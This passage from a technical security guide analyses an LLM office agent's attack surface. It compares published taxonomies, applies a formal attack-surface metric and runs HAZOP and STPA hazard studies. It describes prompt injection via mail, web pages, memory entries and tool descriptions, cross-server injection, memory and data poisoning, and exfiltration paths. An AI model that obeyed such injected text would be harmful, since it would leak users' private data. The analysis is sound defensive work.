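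In another of the published vulnerabilities, Roo-Code received a login code over an unencrypted connection, so someone watching the network could have read it. This involved no hostile text, so a team that searched only for text entering the model's context would have overlooked that interface. The office agent's harness has no such login step, but its team can know that only by checking the code that has nothing to do with the model.

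### Comparing the list with published ones

A team can use published lists to check for anything it has forgotten. The lists divide the attack surface into different numbers of parts, partly because they are dividing different things.

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that order food and book travel, lists four components of an agent: instructions, user input, memory retrieval and tool use. It also lists five attack surfaces, defined as the points where an adversary can influence the agent while it runs. Zhu and colleagues divide the attack surface of a coding agent into six parts according to what the adversary controls. Chu lists seven layers, from the model itself to the governance of the whole system.

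The table places the office agent's nine entry points in three of these lists. Some placements are judgement calls because the authors had other kinds of agent in mind.

| Entry point | Five surfaces (Risky-Bench) | Six surfaces (HarnessSecurity-Bench) | Seven layers (Chu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | User instruction | Direct user input | Tool execution |
| Mail | External environment | External services | Tool execution |
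| Web page | External environment | External services | Tool execution |
| Project file | External environment | Repository files | Tool execution |
| Command output | Tool feedback | Tool interfaces | Tool execution |
| Instruction file | Agent codebase | Instructions and skills | Tool execution |
| Retrieved memory entry | Agent memory | Knowledge and memory | Memory |
| Tool description | No clear place | Tool interfaces | Ecosystem |
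| Result from external server | Tool feedback | Tool interfaces | Tool execution |

Most of the differences are only in how the interfaces are grouped. Zhu and colleagues separate a project file from a web page, while Zheng and colleagues would treat both as part of the environment. A careful team using either list would examine both the file and the page.

A list with more parts doesn't necessarily divide the entry points more finely. Chu's list has the most parts of the three, but seven of the nine entry points fall into one layer, tool execution, and four of the other layers have none. A team could mark tool execution as examined after checking mail but forgetting command output, and the list wouldn't show the omission.

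The five surfaces omit the tool description. Tool feedback covers what a tool returns, but a description arrives before any call. The description does not fit well under the agent's codebase, which includes its governing prompts, because Zheng and colleagues assume that an adversary needs control of the system to change those prompts, while the operator of an external server can change a description without it. Their coarser list of four components has room for the description under tool use.

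Neither the list of five surfaces nor the list of six includes messages from other agents, though Chu has a layer for them. The omission doesn't affect the office agent, which works alone, but it would matter if the company let the agent delegate tasks to other agents.

None of the three lists gives exit points their own entries. Zheng et al. and Zhu et al. define an attack surface by what an adversary can influence or manipulate, so their lists have no separate entry for a requested web address or an argument to the external server. Chu's tool execution layer includes outgoing actions but doesn't list them individually. A team working only from these lists could find all nine of the office agent's entry points and still miss its seven exit points.

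Chu's foundation and ecosystem layers also include tampering with a model during training and with software packages before installation, which the office agent's list omits. The team put both outside its boundary, which is legitimate if it states the exclusion when claiming that the list is complete. A customer told only that the list was complete might reasonably assume that it covered both.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes eight stages of an agent's work: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. These are steps in a process, so they can't serve as a list of interfaces. Five of the office agent's entry points (mail, web pages, project files, command output and results from the server) would all belong to observation, and no outside data enters directly at planning or reflection.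 The stages are more useful for identifying where an attack takes effect after it enters.

Security organisations publish lists of risks and attack techniques, which also differ from lists of interfaces. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software risks, has one top ten for applications built on language models and another for agents. A team that says it has "covered OWASP" needs to name the list and the edition. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

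A tool can cover every category in such a list and still miss vulnerabilities, because a category such as "tool misuse" can include any number of cases, and one working rule is enough to count it as covered. Agent Audit has rules for all ten of OWASP's agentic categories and reports this as coverage of ten out of ten, but it missed two vulnerabilities in its own benchmark.

A single category can also include attacks that need different defenses. Chu describes two real incidents that share the OWASP label "insecure plugin design". In one, a mail server connected to agents secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file caused GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to run an attacker's code. Checking the origin of the server's software would help with the first incident, while the second calls for isolating the tool and limiting what it can do.

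A risk list is most useful when the team asks, for each category, which of the harness's interfaces could carry that kind of attack. If none could, either the category doesn't apply or the interface list is missing an entry, and the team has to find out which.

### Where the research is thin

This last step works only as well as the research behind the published lists, which is uneven. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of the seven layers by four lengths of delay between planting an attack and its effect. The effect may come within one call to the model, later in the same session, in a later session, or after a delay unrelated to sessions, as when a certain phrase activates a hidden trigger in the model's weights. Some papers fit more than one of the 28 cells, so the grid contains 144 entries.

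Attacks that work within one call account for 63 of these entries. Only nine entries (6.3%) fall in the two columns for slower attacks in the top three layers (coordination between agents, ecosystem, and governance), although these columns make up six of the grid's 28 cells (21%).

Chu found no published defence for seven of the 28 cells. Three are in the foundation layer and cover all attacks slower than a single call. Two are in the ecosystem layer, for attacks that work across sessions or after an unlimited delay. Tool execution and coordination each have one, also for attacks that work after an unlimited delay.

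According to Chu, documented attacks exist in three of the seven undefended cells. But Chu's table of papers has entries in six of them, including nine for foundation attacks that persist within a session, so the number with known attacks may be higher than three. One person sorted all the papers, and Chu claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell, which is a large margin for a cell that contains one paper or none.

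An empty cell also doesn't prove that no defence exists, because Chu's search left out most practitioners' conference talks and most companies' internal work. A filled cell may contain only a defence that its authors say should work. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant.

Shahriar and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a review of 274 papers. Most attacks target the stages where an agent reasons and selects an action, and most defences address injection. Few studies examine messages between agents or the output of the reflection stage.

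A team should therefore keep an interface on its list even if no published list mentions it. Researchers have only recently paid attention to some interfaces, such as memory. The office agent's memory store belongs in the cell for memory attacks that cross sessions, where the number of papers rose from three to six when Chu extended the search by a year. Three kinds of defence in Chu's survey are claimed to cover that cell, but no benchmark in the survey can show whether they work.

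## Measuring the surface with the formal attack surface metric

The office agent's team has a list of nine entry points and seven exit points. It also needs to know which attacks such a list covers, and whether a change such as adding a tool makes the attack surface larger. Researchers studied both questions for ordinary software in the 2000s and developed a metric with formal definitions and a theorem. Much of the metric also applies to agents, but its method of adding up danger does not.

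### Howard's count of Windows features

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, devised the first version of the metric. He chose 17 features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. He gave each a weight based on his expertise and added up the weights of all the instances on a running machine. Howard, Pincus and Wing extended the list to 20 features and published the weights in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. An open socket counts 1.0, and a file that gives everyone full control counts 0.7. A service (a program that runs in the background) counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

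The totals agreed with experience. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 in its default state and 395.4 after the researchers applied the company's security checklist. Windows 2000's score fell from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down this way had escaped the Code Red worm.

Howard and his co-authors warn against reading much into the total, because it adds unlike things. By their weights, three files that anyone can alter score 2.1, the same as one service that starts by default with administrator rights. The sum also ignores connections between features, so an open socket adds 1.0 whether or not the service behind it has administrator rights.

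A list drawn from past attacks can't support a claim of completeness, because it leaves out any feature that nobody has attacked yet. Such a list is also hard to transfer to another system. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe trying this method on Linux. They found 14 kinds of feature in public security bulletins but no systematic way to weight them, so they counted every instance equally.

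### Entry points, exit points and the triple

Manadhata and Wing then replaced the history of attacks with a model of the system itself, called an input/output automaton. It describes a program as a set of states, some of them starting states, and a set of actions that move the program between states. The environment controls the input actions, and the program controls the other two kinds, output and internal actions.

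Each method in the program (a named block of code that other code can call) becomes an action, with a precondition that must hold before the action can happen and a postcondition that holds afterwards. The environment consists of the adversary, a data store and all other systems, each of which is also an automaton. Data passes between two automata when an output action of one has the same name as an input action of the other, and the two actions happen at the same time.

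A direct entry point is an input action of the system that is also an output action of the adversary, the data store or another system. A method therefore counts if an outsider calls it with data, if it reads stored data, or if it calls another system and receives a result. The last case covers the results the office agent gets from the external server, even though the agent started the exchange.

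An indirect entry point is an internal action that receives outside data from another entry point. Formally, the sending action's postcondition must imply the receiving action's precondition, and the same data item must appear in both. The definition is recursive, so if ten actions pass outside data along a chain, all ten are entry points. The definitions of direct and indirect exit points mirror these for data leaving the system.

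Outsiders connect to the system through channels, such as sockets. An untrusted data item is stored data that both the system and the adversary can access across runs, and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. Manadhata and Wing write the attack surface as a triple of sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩. M holds every entry point and exit point, C holds the channels, and I holds the untrusted data.

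For the office agent, C is the set of its five channels and I is the set of its four kinds of stored data. The team's nine entry points and seven exit points correspond to the direct part of M, counted by interface instead of by method. The team would learn little from adding the indirect points, because nearly every method in the loop qualifies. The code that assembles the context, the model call, the parser and the permission check all receive outside data. These counts treat the model as part of the system. If another company runs the model on its own computers, a strict reading would add an exit point and an entry point for the call to it.

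The team can also use the definitions to check the list. Every channel must serve at least one direct entry or exit point, and every direct point must have a channel. If the team found a network connection in the code with no entry or exit point attached, they would know the list was missing something.

### Why a larger surface admits more attacks

Manadhata and Wing call system A's attack surface larger than system B's if each of A's three sets contains everything in B's corresponding set and at least one contains something more. They define a potential attack as any possible sequence of actions that includes at least one of the system's inputs or outputs. This definition is broad enough to include an honest request to summarise a report.

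Their theorem states that if system A has a larger attack surface than system B, A admits every potential attack that B admits and at least one more. It assumes that both systems face the same adversary in the same environment, and that they are identical apart from A's extra resources. It also assumes that every action can happen in some state the system can reach.

To prove this, suppose A has one method, m, that B lacks. A can do everything B can do, so every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A. Since m can happen, A has at least one sequence that includes m, and B has none. If the extra resource is a channel, some direct entry or exit point in A needs that channel. B can't perform that action, so A also has an extra method and the same argument applies. The argument for an extra data item is similar.

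The channel step fails if one method can use either of two channels. For example, a second mailbox that the same code reads would add a channel but no new method. The result is about one set containing another, although the paper describes it as a larger number of attacks. A program that can repeat an action has infinitely many possible sequences, so counting them wouldn't separate the two systems.

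The assumption that everything else stays the same can fail for agents. When the team adds a tool, the harness puts the tool's description in the context, which can change how the model uses its existing tools. The theorem still applies if the team assumes the model can request any tool at any time, as it did when it drew its cautious graph of the harness.

A larger attack surface doesn't always mean worse security. A method that writes to a log file is an exit point, so adding an audit log enlarges the surface even if the log helps catch attackers.

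### Damage potential and effort

The theorem can't rank two systems if each has something the other lacks. Manadhata and Wing therefore give each resource a number, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. They estimate a method's damage potential from its privilege, a channel's from its protocol and a data item's from its type. In all three cases they estimate effort from the access rights an attacker would need. If d is damage potential and e is effort, the measurement consists of three sums:

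⟨ Σ d(m)/e(m) over M, Σ d(c)/e(c) over C, Σ d(i)/e(i) over I ⟩

An estimate of risk would also multiply each ratio by the probability that the resource has a flaw someone can exploit. Manadhata and Wing set this probability to 1, because a method with no known flaw may turn out to have one. For an agent, this means assuming that some injection will work through every entry point, so the score stays the same when the company switches to a model that resists injection better. This is fine for listing places to examine, but a customer who wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed needs a different measurement.

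Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, applied the method to two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They gave root privilege (full control of the computer) a damage potential of 5 and an ordinary user's privilege 3. They gave access without logging in an effort of 1 and access after logging in 3. Courier had 56 entry and exit points that ran as root and needed no login, 31 that ran as root after a login, and 142 that ran with a user's privilege after a login. The sum is 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3, or about 473.7. The paper reports 522.00, which doesn't match its own counts.

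Cyrus scored 383.60 on methods, which is lower than either figure for Courier. It also scored lower on data, 66.50 against 72.13, but Courier scored lower on channels, 2.25 against 3.25. The metric doesn't combine the three numbers, so someone choosing between the servers has to decide which dimension matters most.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Manadhata and colleagues tested this on two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD, with 107 entry and exit points, and Wu-FTPD, with 109. With a small gap between the weights for successive privilege levels and a large gap for access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a large gap for privilege and a moderate one for access rights, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. The mail servers kept their order under almost all the weights tested, because Courier had many more entry and exit points.

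The formula for combining the weights matters too. Heumann, Keller and Türpe score a web application on 22 features in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, using weights they chose by judgement. They square the scores, add them and take the square root. The music site last.fm scored 35.74 on this scale. Its cookies scored 25, which contributed 625 of the 1,277 points under the square root. A plain sum would have given cookies a much smaller share.

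### How the authors tested the metric

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure, and 85% agreed about data. Seventy per cent accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% rejected it. Only 45% thought a channel's protocol indicated its damage potential, and the same share thought a data item's type did. Those who disagreed said damage depends on the method that processes the data.

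The researchers also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006 and drew 202 observations from them. All 202 mentioned a method that an attacker would use, 170 mentioned a channel, and 108 mentioned a data item. Severity ratings tended to be higher when the method had more privilege and lower when an attacker needed more access rights.

This is modest support for the metric. A bulletin describes a flaw in code, so it will almost always mention a method. Microsoft rates severity by a flaw's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which closely resemble damage potential and effort. The correlation therefore shows that the metric matches Microsoft's judgement, not that attackers succeed more often against systems with high scores. In 2007 the researchers still planned to compare scores with real attacks.

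Manadhata and Wing later added that most of the security patches they studied, in programs such as Firefox, reduced the measured attack surface. They also cite worms that failed against versions of Windows with smaller surfaces. The Sasser worm, for example, used an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but it didn't affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators. Heumann and colleagues caution that code quality and users' behaviour also affect security, so the expected link between a smaller surface and fewer vulnerabilities may not appear in practice.

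### From 63 paths to 80

In many programs, data from one entry point can reach only some of the exits. But the team's cautious graph of the office agent includes all 9 × 7 = 63 paths because, according to *PACE* (2026), agents process outside text in the same context that produces their actions.

Suppose the company adds a calendar tool that can read and write appointments. Invitations from other people bring in outside text, and new appointments can send text out, so the tool adds one entry point and one exit point. The number of paths rises to 10 × 8 = 80. Of the 17 new paths, seven run from the calendar to the old exits, nine run from the old entry points to the calendar, and one runs from the calendar back to itself. In general, a tool of this kind adds n + m + 1 paths to an agent with n entry points and m exit points.

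The list of interfaces grows by an eighth, from 16 to 18, while the number of paths grows by more than a quarter. If nobody has to approve calendar changes, the number of paths without human review rises from 45 to 60.

Software analysts have started to check the data flowing into and out of tools. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes an analyser that traces harmful data into a tool server with a request and back out with the result. It scanned 15,452 servers, and the researchers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them.

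Checking each server on its own can still miss paths that run through the model. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server and a banking server connected to the same assistant. The weather server can't query the banking server, but it can return text that includes an instruction for the assistant to do so. Any connected server therefore has a route to the data of all the others.

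*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found 121 servers with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can reach the network. Only two of the servers it examined had all three kinds of tool and could support a complete data theft alone. But there are 121 × 149 × 89, or about 1.6 million, ways to choose one server of each kind, including a few that choose the same server more than once.

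These paths also work in practice. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models on 100 ordinary requests, each combined with five injected instructions. On average, the attacks made agents misuse their tools in 90.55% of cases when the agent decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when it planned first. More recent models resist injection better, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today, but they show that outside text can reach powerful tools.

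The figure of 63 counts pairs of endpoints, not the routes between them. For example, an email could lead the agent to write a file, read it later and then send a reply. Each extra round of the loop allows more routes, so their number is unlimited unless the harness limits the number of rounds.

### What a sum of fixed weights misses

Manadhata and Wing estimate a method's damage potential from its own privilege, which is misleading for an agent. The code that fetches mail may only have permission to read a mailbox, but an email that takes control of the model's next action can do whatever the agent's most powerful tool allows. Each entry point therefore has the damage potential of the most powerful exit it can reach. The administrators made a similar point when they said that damage depends on the method that processes the data.

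The table shows the effect with illustrative weights. Shell commands have a damage potential of 10, sent mail has 5 and the other exits have 4 or less. Effort is 1 where a stranger can supply the text, 2 where an outsider must run the external server or first get something into memory, and 4 where the attacker needs inside access. The fixed score gives every entry point a damage potential of 1, on the reasoning that reading text does little harm by itself. The inherited scores use the damage potential of the most powerful exit instead.

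| Entry point | Effort | Fixed score | Inherited score with shell | Inherited score without shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Web page | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Command output | 1 | 1 | 10 | none |
| Retrieved memory entry | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Tool description | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Result from external server | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| User message | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Project file | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
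| Instruction file | 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Total | | 5.25 | 52.5 | 21.25 |

Removing the shell also removes command output, which leaves eight entry points, six exit points and 48 paths. The fixed total falls from 5.25 to 4.25, only because command output is gone. A fixed sum that included the exits would also subtract the shell's own 10 points, but mail would still score 1. The inherited total falls from 52.5 to 21.25, because each of the other eight entry points is now half as dangerous.

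The formal model does allow for this. Manadhata and Wing write that a method's damage potential determines how many other methods can follow it in a sequence of actions. Without the shell, fewer actions can follow a hostile mail, so its damage potential should fall. The error comes from not updating the weights when the agent's tools change.

They also discuss a related weakness. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores worse than one with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first seems safer. They don't expect such extremes when people compare similar systems. But two versions of the same agent may differ only in whether they have a shell, which is an extreme resource because it can often replace several other tools.

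The inherited score leaves out the person who approves shell commands and outgoing mail. If the team trusted that person to stop every harmful request, the highest remaining damage potential would be 4, the value for written files. The total would then be 21 with the shell and 17 without it, so removing the shell would seem to achieve little. The score also counts only the most powerful exit, so it misses attacks that need two steps, such as reading a project file and then passing a line of it to the external server. It also misses memory entries that do harm only in combination.

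Recent metrics for agents are also mostly counts or sums. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines the attack surface as the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools visible to the model at each step. A second version weights each tool by its risk. Measuring at every step is an improvement because a harness can hide tools that a task doesn't need. If the office agent's harness hid the shell while the agent handled mail, the unweighted count would fall by one, whereas the inherited score for mail would fall by half. An agent with no tools would have a perfect score of zero, so the paper also measures how often a task requires a tool that is missing.

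*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's privilege as α|C| + β log(|A| + 1), where C is the set of credentials the agent can use, A is the set of actions it can take, and α and β are weights. The logarithm makes each new action add less to the score than the one before, but in the office agent each new exit opens a path from every entry point. The formula also counts a shell command the same as any other action.

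In their experiments, the way agents were combined raised the risk of compromise, which no list of interfaces would show. One agent had a 0.24 probability of compromise. With seven agents and a controller that carried out any action proposed by at least one of them, the probability was 0.86. If the seven agents were compromised independently, it would be 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85, so the controller's rule is enough to explain nearly all of the increase.

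### Which attacks the model covers

The model can include an attack that nobody has recognised in advance. Any attack that sends data into the system or takes data out of it must use an input or output action, and every sequence that contains such an action is a potential attack by definition. So if the list of actions is complete, every attack of this kind uses at least one action on the list, which Howard's features did not guarantee.

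The guarantee depends on the list, and the lists that Manadhata and colleagues made had gaps. They identified direct entry points by searching for calls to certain library functions that receive data, so they would have missed a method that used any other function. They had no tool that could find all the indirect points automatically. They found channels and data items by watching the programs run, and they warn that this can miss some. The problem is worse for larger systems. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) judged it impractical to list every action and resource of Linux.

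Some attacks don't fit the model. Manadhata and Wing exclude side channels, which reveal information through something other than the program's output, such as how long it takes to respond. If the office agent replied more slowly whenever it found a client's name in its files, a stranger could learn who the clients were from the delay alone. Manadhata and Wing also exclude covert channels, in which a program deliberately signals through something not meant to carry data, and attacks in which one user of a system harms the others by using up its resources.

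The model also has a fixed set of actions, while an agent can create new ones. Suppose the office agent uses its shell to start a program that opens a network port and accepts connections from strangers. The computer now has an entry point that wasn't on the list, and data can come in through it without another shell command. The team could treat the changed system as a new automaton and measure it again, but only if they noticed the change.

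A third gap is that the sequences in Manadhata and Wing's definition contain only actions, not the data that passes through them. Suppose the agent receives a CV by mail and sends a reply. The sequence is the same whether the CV is honest or contains a hidden instruction, and whether the reply is harmless or discloses a salary. The metric therefore can't show any benefit from a defence that examines the content of mails.

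Manadhata and Wing's attack surface also doesn't depend on the adversary's abilities. Zheng and colleagues count only the interfaces that an adversary could use "under a given access assumption". Their definition can produce a shorter list, but the list may be incomplete if the assumption is wrong. Manadhata and Wing's definition is safer for a coverage claim because the team doesn't have to guess who will attack.

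Finally, the metric compares similar systems and doesn't give an absolute level of safety. A score of 52.5 for the office agent would mean nothing to a customer without a second version scored with the same weights. Even then the comparison may not be clear. If the company removes the shell and adds the calendar tool, and anyone can send an invitation, the agent still has nine entry points, seven exit points and 63 paths. The theorem doesn't apply, because each version has something the other lacks. The fixed total for the entry points is still 5.25, but the inherited total falls from 52.5 to 26.25 if the calendar can do no more damage than sent mail.

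## Running a guideword-based hazard study

A list of the office agent's interfaces doesn't describe what could go wrong at each one. To support a deviation claim, the team has to consider, one at a time, how each of the agent's 16 data flows (nine in and seven out) could depart from what the designers intended.

Safety engineers have run guideword-based hazard studies since the 1970s, and two of their methods suit an LLM agent. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) examines flows, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) examines actions. Both give the team a finite table to fill in, but researchers have measured how much such studies miss, and their results show that a completed table may still omit hazards.

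### How HAZOP works

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where engineers use it to look for dangers in a plant before it starts operating. A group of people who know the system well works through it in five steps:

1. Divide the system into nodes. In a plant, a node might be a pipe between two tanks.
2. Write down the design intent of each node, which is what should happen there.
3. Choose the properties that matter, such as temperature, pressure and flow.
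4. Join each guideword to each property. "More" and "temperature" give a temperature that is too high, and "reverse" and "flow" give a product that runs backwards.
5. For each deviation that could happen, record its possible causes, its consequences, the safeguards already in place and any further action needed.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots that work near people. Guiochet explains that a guideword is meant to stimulate ideas and start a discussion. It doesn't matter if two analysts interpret the same word differently, as long as somebody identifies the hazard.

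IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP, has 11 guidewords. For the office agent, the nodes are the 16 flows. The team chooses four properties for each flow: content (what the text contains), source (who wrote it), authority (whose permission it carries) and timing (when it arrives or leaves). This gives 16 × 4 × 11 = 704 cells.

Guiochet's study of a mobile factory robot with an arm suggests that a table of this size is manageable. One analyst considered 1,694 deviations, and the whole study took less than half a person-month. At that pace, 704 cells would take less than a working week.

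Some cells make little sense, such as "early" paired with "content". The team should mark these as not applicable and give a reason instead of leaving them blank.

### Eleven deviations in one flow

Memory retrieval is one of the 16 flows, so it accounts for 44 of the 704 cells. The team writes the flow's design intent as follows. When a task begins, the harness gives the model the three stored entries most relevant to that task. Each entry records something the employee said or approved that is still true. The model uses the entries as background, not as permission to do anything new.

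The table shows one deviation for each guideword.

| Guideword | General meaning | Property | Deviation in memory retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing intended happens | Content | The harness retrieves no entries |
| More | Too much | Authority | The model treats a note as permission to act |
| Less | Too little | Authority | The model treats the employee's firm rule as a suggestion |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Content | An entry contains a true fact and an added instruction |
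| Part of | Only some of it happens | Content | The harness retrieves a rule without the entry that limits it |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Content | A summary has lost the word "not", so a ban reads as permission |
| Other than | Something different happens | Source | An entry recorded as the employee's words came from a stranger's email |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Timing | The agent acts now on a change planned for next month |
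| Late | Too late by the clock | Timing | The harness retrieves an entry that is out of date |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Timing | The harness selects entries before the employee has finished describing the task |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Timing | A rule reaches the model after it has taken the action that the rule forbids |

With the guideword "as well as", one possible deviation is that the agent saves a whole email when it needed only the delivery address, and so stores an instruction along with the address. As a consequence, the model could follow the instruction weeks later, when nobody is looking at the email any more. The existing safeguards are weak because nobody reviews memory writes. One possible action is to store the source of each memory entry with its text.

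The "part of" row leads to a hazard that the other ten guidewords don't prompt. Suppose the store contains the entries "Use the external server to check project schedules" and "Remove client names from anything that leaves the company." When the employee asks the agent to check a schedule, the harness retrieves the entry about the server and two others about schedules, but not the one about client names, because it doesn't mention schedules. The agent then sends the server a schedule that includes clients' names, and nobody reviews what leaves through this exit.

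The harness retrieved three entries, as intended, and added nothing, so "no", "more", "less" and "as well as" don't apply. Every entry records what the employee meant, which rules out "reverse" and "other than", and all three arrived on time. Only "part of" prompts the team to consider what was missing. The team could have the harness load all restrictions in every session, instead of only those that are among the three entries retrieved.

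### Causes that somebody intends

HAZOP teams usually look for accidental causes, such as a stuck valve or a misread gauge. To study an attack surface, they also have to consider who could cause each deviation on purpose and which entry point that person would use.

The missing rule about client names can have either kind of cause. If the rule normally ranks third for schedule requests, an outsider could email the employee a few useful facts about schedules. If the agent saves those facts, they may push the rule out of the top three. Each new entry is true and contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for lies or commands would let them all through.

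*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adds the guideword "perturbed" for data that an outsider has altered. The study examines an underwater robot that uses machine learning to find its dock. Applying the guideword to the collection of training data identifies data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the examples the model learns from.

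For the office agent, recording both accidental and deliberate causes in each of the original 704 cells is safer than adding a twelfth guideword. The new guideword would add 64 cells, for a total of 768, but the team might then think about attackers only in those 64 cells and treat the missing rule as an accident.

Combinations of deviations also matter more when the causes are deliberate. Plant engineers can often give low priority to a hazard that requires two rare failures at once, but an attacker can cause both at the same time. HAZOP considers one deviation at a time, and the 704 cells form 247,456 possible pairs, too many for the team to discuss. The cautious graph of the agent rules out few of them, because in it every entry point can reach every exit. The team could start with pairs that end at one of the five exits that run without review.

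HAZOP also assumes, as Qi and colleagues explain, that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent, but an attacker may not need a deviation. In the maintenance guide example, both steps that exposed the server's credential were routine. If the design intent for the external server is only that the agent may send it project data, then sending it a confidential price list is not a deviation either. The team could write a stricter intent only if it had already thought of the problem.

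### STPA and the 28 prompts

STPA avoids this difficulty by starting from the harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, has developed it since 2004. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes the method in four steps.

The team first lists losses, the outcomes that stakeholders want to avoid. For the office agent, one loss is an outsider obtaining the company's private data. The team then lists hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the context contains both private data and a stranger's text while the agent can send data out through a channel that nobody reviews. The team then negates each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that these three conditions must never occur together.

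In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The employee gives the agent tasks and approves some of its actions. The model chooses actions, and the harness checks them, carries them out and returns the results.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time leads to harm in some situation. The table applies these four types to two of the agent's exits.

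| Type | Sent mail | Memory write |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't tell a supplier that the employee has cancelled an order | The agent doesn't save a restriction that the employee has just set |
| Given when harmful | The agent sends a price list to a competitor | The agent saves a stranger's claim as the employee's own |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends a contract before the employee has finished revising it | The agent saves a decision before the employee confirms it |
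| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps answering another company's automatic replies | An entry stays in force after its project has ended |

The agent has seven exits, so the four types give 28 prompts. This number is small because it ignores the situation in which the agent acts. For example, sending a price list is usually harmless if it goes to the employee's manager but not if it goes to a competitor. If the team distinguishes only whether the context contains a stranger's text and whether it contains private data, each prompt splits into four, for a total of 112. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would give 28,672 prompts.

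In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might happen. An employee approves every outgoing mail, so a scenario for the price list has to explain why the employee would approve sending it. Perhaps it was the thirtieth request of the day and the employee had stopped reading them, or the approval window showed the message but not the attachment.

This scenario also shows that the 28 prompts are incomplete, because they cover the agent's actions but not the employee's. Approving a mail and approving a shell command are control actions too, and either can be unsafe. Including these two actions would add eight prompts.

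### STPA on language-model systems

Hong and colleagues tried STPA on a simple assistant that recommends walking trails. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with each step, while people made the main decisions. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the system, from walkers to local businesses, and 145 possible losses. GPT-4o produced 1,159 hazards for these losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. The researchers merged similar hazards, which left 50. They say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards, such as that the assistant might send people into ecologically sensitive areas.

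They designed controls for three of the 50 hazards and then examined one control action in detail, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions. This showed them that their own monitoring plan was naive, because it included a dashboard but nothing to ensure that an operator would check it regularly or keep checking it after too many alerts.

In the example, a few people with a model generated a long list quickly, but nobody compared it with an independent list, so its completeness is unknown. Reducing 1,159 hazards to 50 also created many chances to lose a distinct hazard by merging it into a more general one.

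In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start from hazards and derive rules that software can check. Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, updating an event and sending an email. A user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason in its email about the change. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

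The STPA led to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details and no private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending an event about any change to it. These are still too vague for a program to check. The first, for example, allows an email to include an event's title but doesn't specify which event's. The researchers turned the requirements into two precise rules. The first is that all details of an event must be kept private from anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. The second is that each update to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee.

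They wrote these rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic, and used its analyser to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. A harness can enforce such rules by checking each call before carrying it out.

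This result applies to the Alloy model, which assumes that every piece of data has a correct label for who may see it. Doshi and colleagues also chose an agent with one narrow job. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because it is hard to say precisely what they must never do. The office agent, which can run any command on the employee's computer, is much closer to a general-purpose agent than to their calendar assistant.

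### What a full table guarantees

A program can generate the 704 HAZOP cells and the 28 STPA prompts, and a reader can check that the team filled in every one. The table is therefore exhaustive for the nodes, properties and guidewords the team chose, but nothing guarantees that those are the right ones.

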